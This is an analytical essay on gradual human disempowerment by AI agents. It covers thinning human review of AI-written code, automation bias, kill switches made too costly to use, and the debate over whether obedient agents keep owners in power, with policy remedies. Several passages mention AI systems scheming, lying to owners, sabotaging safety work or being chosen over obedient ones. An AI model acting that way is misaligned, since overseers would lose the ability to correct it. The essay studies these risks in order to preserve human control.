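Programmers have already run into the shortage of human attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

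By April 2026, active developers were proposing 2.09 times as many changes each as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. There were 3.1 times as many changes in total but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
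| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved most of the extra ones without comment.

The quality of the software doesn't seem to have suffered much. The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went into the codebase, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature. People also still checked AI's work. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to go in after a person first looked at them.

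This is good evidence that a company can double its output and hand much of its checking to AI without a sudden drop in quality, but weaker evidence about faults that take longer to appear. A company reverses a change only if somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out harms that their measures miss, such as code becoming harder to maintain. They also consider this company an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit what developers could spend on AI tools.

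The figures on reversed changes are even weaker evidence of control, because a program can work perfectly when nobody at the company understands it. Evidence on whether developers understand code written with AI is mixed. He and colleagues cite research finding that AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code, but also an experiment in which developers had no more trouble building on code written with AI's help than on code written without it. Managers at the company increased their own output by about 86% when they adopted AI, more than any other group, so some of them may have become more directly involved in the work even as fewer people read each change.

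He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go in without human review, set targets for how thorough the remaining reviews should be, and track the code that people no longer read. The company had measured its success by counting completed changes, which showed the gain in speed but not the loss of human review.

### Why supervisors defer

A supervisor with plenty of time might still approve bad decisions, because people tend to accept what an automated system tells them, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to watch the instruments in a simulated flight. Some also had a computer aid that usually pointed out problems correctly. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time. Students with the same instruments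 but no aid missed only 3% of these problems.

Experts also defer to AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the scans right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced got 45%. Experience helped a good deal, so it is worrying that firms may stop hiring the juniors who would become experienced supervisors.

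But people don't always defer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often refused to use it, even when its forecasts had been better than a person's. People are therefore most likely to defer to agents whose mistakes are rare or hard to see.

A supervisor who intervenes might also make decisions worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Where AI was better than people, adding a person tended to lower the quality of decisions. A firm that judges its supervisors only by accuracy will therefore have less and less reason to keep them as its agents improve.

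But a supervisor who can't make a single timber order more accurate may still notice that the firm is buying cheap timber from a forest its directors would rather protect. To notice and correct this, she needs to understand the agents' goals and be able to change them. Approving an order every 14 seconds gives her little chance to do either.

Governments often require human supervision without checking whether people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight they require. Green also warned that these policies could encourage governments to use faulty systems by making them seem safe. In that case, nominal human control could be worse than openly admitting that nobody is checking the systems.

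### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A software failure at Knight Capital, a US firm that handled about a tenth of the country's share trading, shows how little a supervisor can do when a system acts much faster than people. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed one. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, old code on that server started sending orders and didn't stop.

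Over about 45 minutes, the system sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight ended up with billions of dollars' worth of shares it hadn't meant to trade and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a three-minute check would have cost $30 million. Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

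People were in charge of the system throughout. Before the market opened, the system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the staff could see that something was wrong but couldn't tell what. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run the old code too. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that would block an order.

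Knight's system was ordinary software with a simple fault, and an AI agent might have noticed that its own orders made no sense. Share trading is also far faster than most business. Agents buying timber would struggle to do comparable damage in 45 minutes, because people have to load the timber onto lorries. But more firms will face Knight's problem if their agents deal mainly with other agents, because neither side will wait for a person. In such markets an automatic limit protects a firm much better than a person watching a screen. The SEC already required firms like Knight to have such limits, and fined Knight $12 million for breaking this and related rules.

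### What Microsoft says people should keep

Some AI developers now promise to preserve human control. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI, which *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026) linked to growing concern in the industry. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if they can complete it only by getting around the rules.

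The following month Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed rules for companies that use AI. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model at any time, even during a task. Nadella compares advanced models to powerful employees, who might make mistakes or be influenced by an attacker without being malicious. Companies already restrict what such employees can do and keep records of their actions, and Nadella wants companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

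The two proposals fit together well because Microsoft's code concerns how a model should behave, while Nadella's brake would sit outside the model and so should work even if the model behaved badly. Nadella also wants readable, unalterable records of every important action, and audits that don't depend on the model under review. These would help a supervisor see what agents do, but would be less help in understanding it. Nadella calls transparent reasoning "non-negotiable" but accepts that it isn't enough, because no one yet knows how to ensure that a model's account of its work is faithful.

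Neither proposal gives the supervisor more time. Even a perfect record of 2,000 actions takes 100 hours to read at three minutes per action. Nadella's principle is that no important outcome should depend on a single model. The furniture maker could satisfy it by buying agents from two suppliers and switching whenever one failed. That would protect the company from a faulty model, but it still couldn't buy timber without AI.

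Both documents are also statements of intent. The code was a draft that Microsoft had not yet used in training, and other companies are not obliged to follow Nadella's advice. Even if they do, who chooses the authorised person and whose interests that person serves will matter as much as whether the brake works.

### A stop button too expensive to use

The value of a stop button depends on what happens after someone presses it. Suppose the furniture maker's directors suspect that their buying agents have a fault that would cost the firm $1 million if left alone. They can switch the agents off in a second, but they need three weeks to find out whether the fault is real.

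In the first year, the firm still has trained buyers who can take over. Stopping the agents costs $20,000 in overtime and more expensive timber, so the directors should do it if they think the chance of a fault is above 2%. Six years later, the buyers are gone. Without the agents, the factory would have to close for three weeks, at a cost of $200,000 a week. The directors should now stop the agents only if they think the chance of a fault is above 60%.

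| | Year 1 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to switch the agents off | One second | One second |
| Cost of three weeks without them | $20,000 | $600,000 |
| Chance of a fault that justifies stopping | 2% | 60% |

The button works equally well in both years, so an inspector who tested it would find nothing wrong. But in year 7 the directors would sensibly ignore a 50% chance of losing $1 million. If three weeks without agents cost more than $1 million, they would keep the agents running even if they were certain of the fault. They have even less reason to stop the agents when the harm falls on somebody else. If the agents were buying illegally logged timber, the directors might compare the cost of closing the factory only with the fine, and ignore the damage to the forest.

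Being able to stop agents remains useful for smaller problems. If one of the 50 agents starts ordering the wrong wood, the manager can stop it and let the other 49 share its work. This works no matter how dependent the firm has become on its agents, as long as the others don't have the same fault. Agents that run on the same model may well share it, and then the manager has to either stop them all or leave them all running.

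The power to stop the agents is least useful if the directors object to the way all of them do business. The directors could stop the agents, but with no one else to buy timber, they would have to restart them before the factory ran out. A government could face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. A minister may have the legal right to switch off the agents that pay pensions, but if no remaining staff can make the payments, pensioners will go without money until the minister switches the agents back on.

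## If every agent obeys its owner, do people still lose power?

A minister who depends on AI agents to pay pensions has less to fear if the agents always obey. But Kulveit and colleagues think people could still lose their influence even if every agent carried out its owner's wishes. Sceptics reply that people could invest, govern and compete through their obedient agents, and would have no reason to give up power. This is the main dispute about gradual disempowerment, and much of it depends on who owns the agents.

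### The case that owners stay in charge

Davidson makes the fullest sceptical case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either require AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. Davidson can imagine everyone losing power to obedient AI, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

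The economic argument starts from the fact that somebody has to receive the economy's income. If agents and machines run the whole furniture factory, nobody there earns a wage, but the shareholders, who are people, still collect the profits. Even if governments one day let AI systems earn wages, Davidson expects competition between cheap copies to push those wages down to the cost of the copies' computing power, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax any surplus and give it to people. One of Kulveit's co-authors objects that some companies earn far more than their costs for years despite competition, because they are large or because everyone already uses their product.

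Davidson also sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI systems own property. An owner can let an agent make money unsupervised and still keep the money.

If people stay rich, Davidson expects them to keep their influence over culture as well. AI may produce most films and news, but people will decide what to pay for. Those who fall for manipulative content will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are doing well.

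The argument about the state concerns the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. With truthful and very capable advisers, they would know if they were about to lose control. They are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish a rival who broke an agreement. In the worst case, they could sit in a bunker while their agents fought over markets and territory, then take charge of whatever the agents had won.

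Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems could work on the problem during the years when people were gradually losing influence. They would probably make progress if they were reasonably honest, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

Readers who commented on Kulveit and colleagues' paper raised similar doubts. One thought complete disempowerment unlikely as long as owners could stop their AI systems from telling serious lies, AI systems had no strong property rights, and no war became so desperate that people would risk destroying humanity to win it. But this reader also saw perhaps a 20% chance that AI able to replace people would scheme against them, and perhaps a 10% chance that it would tell serious lies even without scheming. Another reader put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment,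 extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy at about 40%, compared with about 10% for a direct AI takeover. The 40% is hard to use in this dispute because it combines gradual disempowerment, which sceptics doubt, with concentration of power, which they expect.

### Copying the winning strategy

Sceptics often rely on an idea from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if they were second. Both players can't win, so no such strategy exists.

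Christiano applies the same thought to a future in which some AI systems pursue their own aims while most people have agents that obey them. His argument has four steps.

1. People start with most of the world's wealth, computing power and legal authority.
2. Whatever an AI system could do to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources could have their agents do as well.
3. People therefore keep roughly the share of influence they started with.
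4. They hold it in a flexible form, such as money, and can decide later what to use it for.

Suppose a retired timber buyer has $1 million and an obedient agent to invest it, and an AI system that nobody controls also has $1 million. Both earn 20% a year. If the AI system finds that data centres are the best investment, the buyer's agent can invest in them too. After 20 years each has about $38 million, so the buyer still owns half of their combined wealth, even though she has never understood any of her investments.

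The table shows what happens to her share if the two are not quite equal.

| The buyer's situation | Her share after 20 years | Her share after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| She copies the AI system exactly | 50% | 50% |
| She loses a fifth of her money at the start | 44% | 44% |
| She spends some of her returns, so her wealth grows by 15% a year | 30% | 15% |
| She can't buy the best investments and earns 10% a year | 15% | 3% |

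A single loss reduces her share by a fixed proportion, however long the contest lasts, but even a small lasting disadvantage eventually pushes it towards zero. In the last row, she has about $45 million after 40 years and is far richer than she ever was, but she directs only 3% of the pair's wealth. This is relative disempowerment, even though neither her agent nor anyone else has disobeyed her.

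So the assumption needs several conditions to hold.

- Her agent has to be as capable as the AI system, and making it obedient can't slow it down year after year.
- She has to be able to make the same investments.
- She has to save as much. People want to enjoy some of their money, while an AI system might reinvest everything.
- Her aims have to be as easy to pursue. An agent can measure profit every second, but it can't easily measure whether her grandchildren will have good lives. She also needs food and clean air, which gives a ruthless rival something to threaten.
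- Somebody has to protect her property from theft and war.
- She has to keep hold of her own aims. If a persuasive AI system talks her into giving it the money, an obedient agent will make the transfer.

Christiano shares the last worry, and mentions that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He also argues that people who save less because they care less about the distant future give AI systems a one-time advantage, but don't change the basic contest. Wei Dai replied in the comments that even a one-time advantage could mean humanity loses much of the future's potential value.

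Dai also sees a conflict between obedience and success, because an agent that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them. Christiano answers that people should give their agents broad instructions. An instruction to make money and keep the owner in control of the company and its profits is better than one to start a car company. This helps the retired buyer, who doesn't need to know which companies to start, but it helps less if she rejects her agent's advice because she doesn't like it.

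Christiano made the assumption for the sake of argument, not as a prediction, so sceptics who rely on it still have to show that its conditions would hold.

### Whose orders?

Kulveit's main reply, in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that the most important agents will work for companies and governments rather than individual people, and will pursue those organisations' interests. Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it.

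Suppose a nurse's pension fund owns shares in the furniture maker, and she wants the firm to keep some human timber buyers. The fund has told its agent to earn the highest safe return, so the agent votes for directors who promise to cut costs, and the directors tell their own agents to raise profits. Every agent obeys its instructions, and the firm dismisses its last buyers even though the nurse, one of its ultimate owners, wanted to keep them. She could ask a personal agent to complain, but if the fund has half a million members, her complaint will have little effect.

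The problem is harder for governments. Kulveit asks whom the US government's agents would obey. If they served the state in general, no particular person would have real power over them, and officials would end up approving whatever the agents proposed. If they served the president personally, the United States would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

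Davidson replies that officials would see their own loss of power coming and change the agents' goals, and that agents that really served the state should protect its people, as the state is supposed to do. This argument is convincing for an organisation with one clear owner, such as a company whose founder holds most of the votes. It is less convincing for a democracy, which divides authority between voters, legislators, courts and officials so that no single person can redirect it. The rules that stop a president from taking over the agents also make it slow and difficult for anyone else to correct them.

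The same question arises in culture. Davidson points out that people will own the AI systems that produce films and news. A co-author answers that people already own the companies that produce clickbait, and that shareholders want those companies to attract attention. An agent that obeys a media company may therefore serve the company's audience badly.

Kulveit adds that money doesn't guarantee cultural influence. Anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money affect right-wing political debate in the United States and reach some of the richest people in the world. Because culture shapes what people want, those who pay for it could be buying what it has led them to want. Davidson's partial answer is that people with harmful tastes tend to lose money and status, but that wouldn't correct a taste that made its owner richer while weakening everyone's influence.

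### What a share certificate is worth

An agent that works for one person can still invest only what that person is allowed to own and able to keep. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) doesn't expect that, by default, humanity will live comfortably off its investments in a competitive AI economy, but accepts that this could happen and thinks it may be close to the best outcome people can hope for.

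One difficulty is knowing what to own. An investor who buys shares in every listed company still misses new companies that grow before they go public. During a rapid change in technology, these may matter most, and Kulveit cites Beren's essay on this point. British landowners had a similar problem in the late nineteenth century, when cheap American grain pushed down farm rents. They still owned the land, but land had become a much smaller part of the economy.

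A comment on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a forum copy of Beren's essay, answers that aristocrats were individuals, not a single class defending its power. Many gained from industry, and some became industrialists. This is a good reason to think that people could stay rich through a similar change. It is less reassuring about whether they would keep power, because the aristocrats who did well by backing industry collectively helped to build a country that aristocrats no longer ran.

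Another difficulty is that many people can't invest in AI companies. A co-author pointed out in the exchange with Davidson that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. Another participant replied that the law would exclude AI systems from these investments at least as strictly as it excludes ordinary people. Wealth would then move to the people who can invest, which supports Davidson's expectation of a powerful few. Such barriers fall when a company lists its shares, but shareholders may still have little control. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes although other people own most of the company.

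Equal access to AI would not spread wealth either. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the argument that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, so each person's share of total wealth stays about where it was when AI took over the work. Someone who owned nothing at that point would still own nothing, because nobody could get ahead by working hard or founding a company once AI did those things too.

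The gap between large and small fortunes might even widen. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* discusses the economist Thomas Piketty's evidence that the rich save more and earn higher returns. For example, the largest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Piketty attributes this to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Cheap AI advice could give smaller investors equally good management, but not the same choice of investments.

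Kulveit argues that property rights last only as long as the state enforces them, though people in countries like the United States and Britain see them as very stable. Davidson replies that this dependence on the state already exists today. A co-author answers that workers can recover from a theft. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and loses $30,000 in savings can still pay next month's rent, but someone who lives entirely on the income from $1 million in shares can't if the government takes the shares.

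Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, imagines even the richest owners losing power. A country at war needs their factories and aircraft. The owners sue, but they have no army and do no useful work, so the state arrests them and takes their property. The same AI systems do the same jobs the next day, and the only change is the owners' names in a government database.

But Borretti's story doesn't show that people in general lose power. Somebody ordered the seizure, and if the state's agents obey that person, power has moved from rich people to a ruler.

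### Kings who kept the crown

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show how a formal owner can lose real power. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from bodies that collected customs duties for the Crown from about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in setting these duties and could spend the money. Today the king has almost no say in either. Kulveit suggests that people might come to own AI companies in much the same way, with agents collecting income in their name while other forces determine what happens to it.

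Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed. James II tried again and was replaced by a successor who accepted tighter limits. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. After that, British monarchs had good reason to give up their remaining powers peacefully. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in a few countries, after which the others surrender to their AI systems without a fight.

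The objection is right about how the change began. But once the threat was there, the monarchy lost much of its remaining power through disuse. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament since 1708, and one who tried it now would probably cause a crisis and lose. The monarchy is therefore good evidence that a ruler can lose a power in practice while keeping it in law, but not that this happens without anyone pushing for it.

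The members of Parliament, merchants and rebels who pushed wanted power for themselves, which a perfectly obedient agent doesn't. If the owner of an AI company became a figurehead, the power would have to go either to other people, such as the company's managers, or to an organisation that carried on under rules nobody could change. Humanity as a whole would be left without power only in the second case.

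The same participant offered a gentler explanation that fits gradual disempowerment better. Most of the best writers were commoners, and kings and aristocrats read them. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty, and some aristocrats came to believe that their class should have less power. In the same way, AI writers might persuade people that humans should have less power. But wit may no longer be scarce in an AI economy. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of AI writing, that might supply all the good arguments and entertainment anyone had time for.

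### The price of staying in charge

Sceptics and supporters disagree most sharply about how much of a disadvantage it is to keep the final say. Competition pushes firms to drop human approval, and the AI commentator Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects it to push people and governments to do the same. As a result, he expects them to set up more and more AI systems that no owner controls in practice, even though none of those systems has rebelled.

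The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Zvi quotes, doubts this. Cowen asks when humans were ever in control, and sees no reason why AI systems in China and the United States would work together against people. A person has always been almost powerless against a society united against them, but societies hardly ever unite in that way. Cowen thinks it is far more likely that the world will be decentralised, with many people owning AI systems that check one another.

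Zvi answers that people can lose power without a conspiracy, just as workers become redundant without companies conspiring against them, and that rivalry between AI systems would only add to the pressure on people to step aside. This addresses Cowen's point about collusion, but not Davidson's about ownership. If an obedient agent wins a market for its owner, the owner has won, however little they did. Zvi's conclusion needs a further condition, such as the owner being unable to get the agent to hand over what it has won, or to give it a new goal.

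One of Kulveit's co-authors tried to supply the missing step with two teams of people and AI. The first tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second tells its AI to do the same, but only in ways that are sure to keep the people in charge. If only the stronger team survives, the co-author expects the first to win, with its people no longer in power. A sceptic replied that the condition should barely weaken the second team, because its AI can seek power in exactly the same way, use a tiny share of its resources to keep its people safe, and ask them at the end what to do with what it has gained.

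The sceptic thinks keeping control is like the investor's single loss at the start, while the co-author thinks it is like earning a lower return every year. Who is right depends partly on whether people can know that their agents are obedient. The cautious firm in the earlier example paid $25,000 a month more than its rival for human approval because its managers weren't sure. If someone could prove that its agents were obedient, the firm could stop paying and lose nothing. Without proof, it would have to keep paying or take the risk, even if the agents were in fact obedient.

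Another co-author, replying to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects that making AI safer will continue to make it less useful. Firms might know how to build an obedient agent and still choose a less obedient one that earns more. Davidson counts this as misaligned AI, so the disagreement is partly about what the term covers. The sceptics consider a world in which people use obedient agents, and say little about one in which such agents exist but lose customers.

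The co-author also thinks some leaders would give up control knowingly. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system take over afterwards. If enough rulers made such deals, others would have to do the same or fall behind before the century ended. Davidson finds it hard to see why so few people couldn't agree to stop. The co-author answers that rivals often fail to agree because there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains. Truthful advisers might not be enough either, since leaders today can hire excellent advisers but often listen to bad ones.

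### Most people, a few people or nobody

The dispute is easier to follow if it separates three outcomes.

| Who keeps influence | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Most people | Most people have obedient agents and either own enough to matter or can still change the government by voting. The state protects their property and their votes. |
| A few people | Agents obey their owners, but a small group owns or commands most of them. The government no longer needs anyone else's work. |
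| No person | Agents serve organisations whose goals nobody can change, competition ruins anyone who keeps the final say, or the agents are not really obedient. |

Obedient agents alone don't lead to the first outcome. An agent can't vote on its owner's behalf or invest money the owner doesn't have. Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone some of the revenue, and require people to invest it and live off the returns. Their income then wouldn't depend on a new government decision every year, though they would still need the state to respect their property.

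The second outcome needs the fewest extra assumptions. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that AI that replaces labour will also make existing powers more effective and harder to displace. Capital here includes factories and data centres as well as money. Nobody has to plan a coup for other people to lose power. Davidson agrees that owners and officials could let markets run until everyone else had lost their influence, and finds this much more convincing than the story that owners lose theirs too.

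Most people might not notice much difference between the second outcome and the third, since they would be powerless in both, but the difference matters in the long run. A small group that still gave the orders could change its mind, share its power or lose it to a rival with better intentions, whereas there would be no one to persuade if no person could change the agents' goals. The small group could also use automated police and soldiers to stay in charge permanently.

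The sceptics therefore have the better argument on one narrow question. If agents obey particular people, and those people can easily give them new goals, it is hard to see how every one of them would lose power. Kulveit's reply about institutions is the best reason to doubt that these conditions will hold, because large organisations already pursue goals that no single member chose. Neither side has tested its view on a company run entirely by agents. A useful test would be whether the owners could make it do something less profitable and still own a working company a few years later.

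## What could slow the transfer or keep it reversible?

Whether owners can still redirect a company run by AI agents will depend partly on what governments and firms do before the owners try. Taxes could slow the transfer of work to agents. Rules that reserve certain decisions and property for people could limit how much is transferred, while wider share ownership, personal AI delegates and faster lawmaking could give people more control. Reserve staff and backup systems would help people regain lost influence.

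Kulveit and colleagues suggest versions of many of these measures, but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them.

### Taxing the work of agents

A tax on AI work makes people cheaper by comparison, so firms wait longer before replacing them. It can also make firms pay for harm they would otherwise ignore. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's ten-firm example, a firm that automates a task costs its rivals $31.50 in sales. If each automated task were taxed by that amount, firms would automate only as much as is best for their combined profits.

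The faster agents get cheaper, the less a tax on them delays the transfer. Suppose a firm hands over a task as soon as an agent costs less than a person. With a 20% tax, the firm waits until the agent's pre-tax price has fallen by another sixth, which may not take long.

| Agents' price halves every | Delay from a 20% tax | Tax needed for a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 3 months | 3,100% |
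| 2 years | 6 months | About 470% |
| 4 years | About a year | About 140% |

A modest tax on AI could spread out job losses if AI prices fall slowly, but it would have little effect if they fall fast. A very high tax would also block harmless uses.

The revenue from a tax on AI may help more than the delay it causes. A government could spend it on retraining, which raises the optimal speed of the transition, or on subsidies for employers who keep people in important jobs. But the tax is hard to define. The furniture maker's buying agent gets it cheaper timber, but no separate "AI revenue" to tax. If the government instead taxes companies that sell agents, the furniture maker can download a free model and run it on its own computers. A finance ministry that came to rely on the tax, as some governments rely on tobacco duty, would also have a reason to want more AI.

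Limits on redundancies would slow the transfer more directly, for example by letting a firm replace no more than a tenth of a department each year. These limits would not affect firms that replace people only as they retire.

### Decisions and property reserved for people

A government can limit the transfer by reserving certain decisions for people. The European Union's 2018 data protection law gave people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A stronger law might require a human judge for every prison sentence or a human officer for every order to use force.

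The cost depends mostly on how many decisions the law covers. Suppose a pensions ministry makes 50 million payments a year and refuses 200,000 claims, and an official needs half an hour to decide a case properly. Having officials decide every refusal would take about 63 people and cost $5 million a year at $80,000 each, while having them decide every payment would take more than 15,000 people and cost $1.25 billion. A law that covers only refusals is cheap enough to survive budget cuts, and refusals are the decisions that hurt people most.

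Human review usually fails because officials approve whatever the agent recommends. A ministry could check for this by having officials decide some cases before they see the recommendation. If their decisions never differ from the agent's on those cases, they may just agree with it. If they often differ on those cases but almost never when officials see the recommendation first, the officials are probably deferring to the agent.

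The best candidates for such a rule are the police, the army and the courts, where human staff can refuse an order. But an army that has to wait for an officer's decision could lose a war to one that doesn't.

Another way to limit the extent of the transfer is to stop AI systems from owning assets. They generally can't own property today, but an agent can run a company that does. A law could require every company to have human owners with the power to replace its agents and change their goals. Most firms would have to change almost nothing, because they already have such owners. The law would also keep profits from building up where no person could claim them.

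A company could get around the law by paying someone to sign as its owner, or by registering in a country without the rule. The law also wouldn't help the nurse whose pension fund pursues returns she doesn't want, because people already own the fund. And if AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, permanently banning them from owning anything might be unjust.

### More control for ordinary people

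If wages stop giving most people influence, owning shares might restore some of that influence. A government could set up a fund that holds part of every large AI company and belongs equally to all citizens. In a country with 50 million adults and AI companies worth $10 trillion, a fifth of those companies would be worth $40,000 per adult. At a 5% return, each adult would receive $2,000 a year. That isn't enough to live on, so the fund would have to own far more or supplement other income.

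Existing shareholders would bear much of the cost. If a company gave the fund new shares equal to 1% of its stock every year, the fund would own a fifth of the company after about 22 years. At 3% a year, it would take about seven and a half years. A country with no AI companies would have to buy shares abroad.

Who casts the fund's votes matters as much as how many shares it holds. If a minister votes on everyone's behalf, the fund gives the government another source of power, while a manager who votes for whatever earns the most leaves citizens with money but little say. Letting citizens vote the shares themselves would avoid both problems, though few people have time to study hundreds of company resolutions.

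AI delegates could help with that. Kulveit and colleagues propose agents that represent individuals faithfully and can keep up with other agents competing for influence. The nurse's delegate might read every resolution her pension fund is considering, ask her about the three she would care about, and find other members who share her view. If 30,000 of the fund's half a million members want timber buyers to be human, their delegates could draft a joint proposal in an afternoon.

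Delegates would also reduce the advantage that lobbyists have over the public. Few people would spend an afternoon fighting a rule that costs them $20, but a delegate might object on their behalf using a dollar's worth of computing power.

But companies will have AI delegates too, with far more computing power than those of individuals. A government consultation that receives ten million well-written comments may need another agent to read them, and then nobody knows whether any person was persuaded. A delegate also needs detailed information about its owner, which makes it well suited to manipulating that person if the company that built it has other aims. Someone who leaves every political question to a delegate may eventually have no views for it to represent.

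Faster lawmaking would help people use the power they still have. If a parliament needs two years to regulate a practice that agents can spread in two months, firms may depend on the practice before the law takes effect. Parliament could let a regulator immediately impose temporary rules that expire after a year unless members vote to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen if a law passes and get their money back if it doesn't. Members might use such a market to estimate how a law would affect employment before voting on it.

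Making decisions quickly has its own dangers. Governments have often abused emergency powers, and if people vote within a week, AI propaganda has to fool them only for that week. Making measures expire automatically protects against some rushed mistakes, but only while members of parliament remain free to vote against renewing them.

### Keeping the ability to take work back

Firms tend to neglect repair capacity because it produces nothing until something goes wrong. With no human buyers left, the furniture maker would lose $600,000 if it stopped its agents for three weeks. Suppose two reserve buyers would cut that loss to $100,000 but cost $140,000 a year to employ. They would pay for themselves only if the firm expected such a stoppage at least once every three and a half years.

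The reserve buyers also benefit people outside the firm, because they can train others and give human sellers someone to deal with. The furniture maker earns nothing from this, so it will employ too few of them unless customers or the government pay. Governments would do best to start with services that people can't live without, such as water, electricity and pensions.

A country that wants 1,000 people able to run its power grid, each with a 40-year career, needs to train only 25 a year. Those people also need practice. The grid operator might give them control for one week a year, just as the competitor's buying team in the earlier example practises on a tenth of the timber. Organisations sometimes relearn old skills as a backup. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because of concern about attacks on electronic systems.

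A reserve team can still fail if the work changes so much that people can no longer do it. Agents might redesign the grid so that it needs a thousand adjustments a second, which people couldn't manage with any amount of training. Keeping the transfer reversible therefore requires some systems to stay simple enough for people to run, even when a more complicated design would be cheaper. It also requires readable records, spare equipment and contracts that the operator can end.

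Banks in the European Union already have to plan how they would leave a supplier of critical technology. But a bank could meet that requirement by planning to switch to another AI supplier. To protect human influence, regulators would need to check whether the bank could make its payments without any AI agents.

### Early warning

People have to notice a loss of control before they can reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track labour's share of income, how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, how complicated laws are becoming, and how far AI is involved in lobbying and the security forces. These mostly measure how far the transfer has gone. Regularly testing how long essential services can run without AI agents would come closer to measuring people's ability to reverse it.

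AI companies have gone further than most in handing work to their own products. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic gives its own current figures and says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. The first two measurements track outsourcing directly, though only at a company that builds the agents.

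Measurement costs less than a tax or a reserve workforce. It fails when companies choose flattering definitions, or when nobody has agreed how to respond to a clear warning. A law could settle the response in advance, for example by requiring a water company that fails its annual week without agents to hire and train people until it passes.

### The cost of holding back alone

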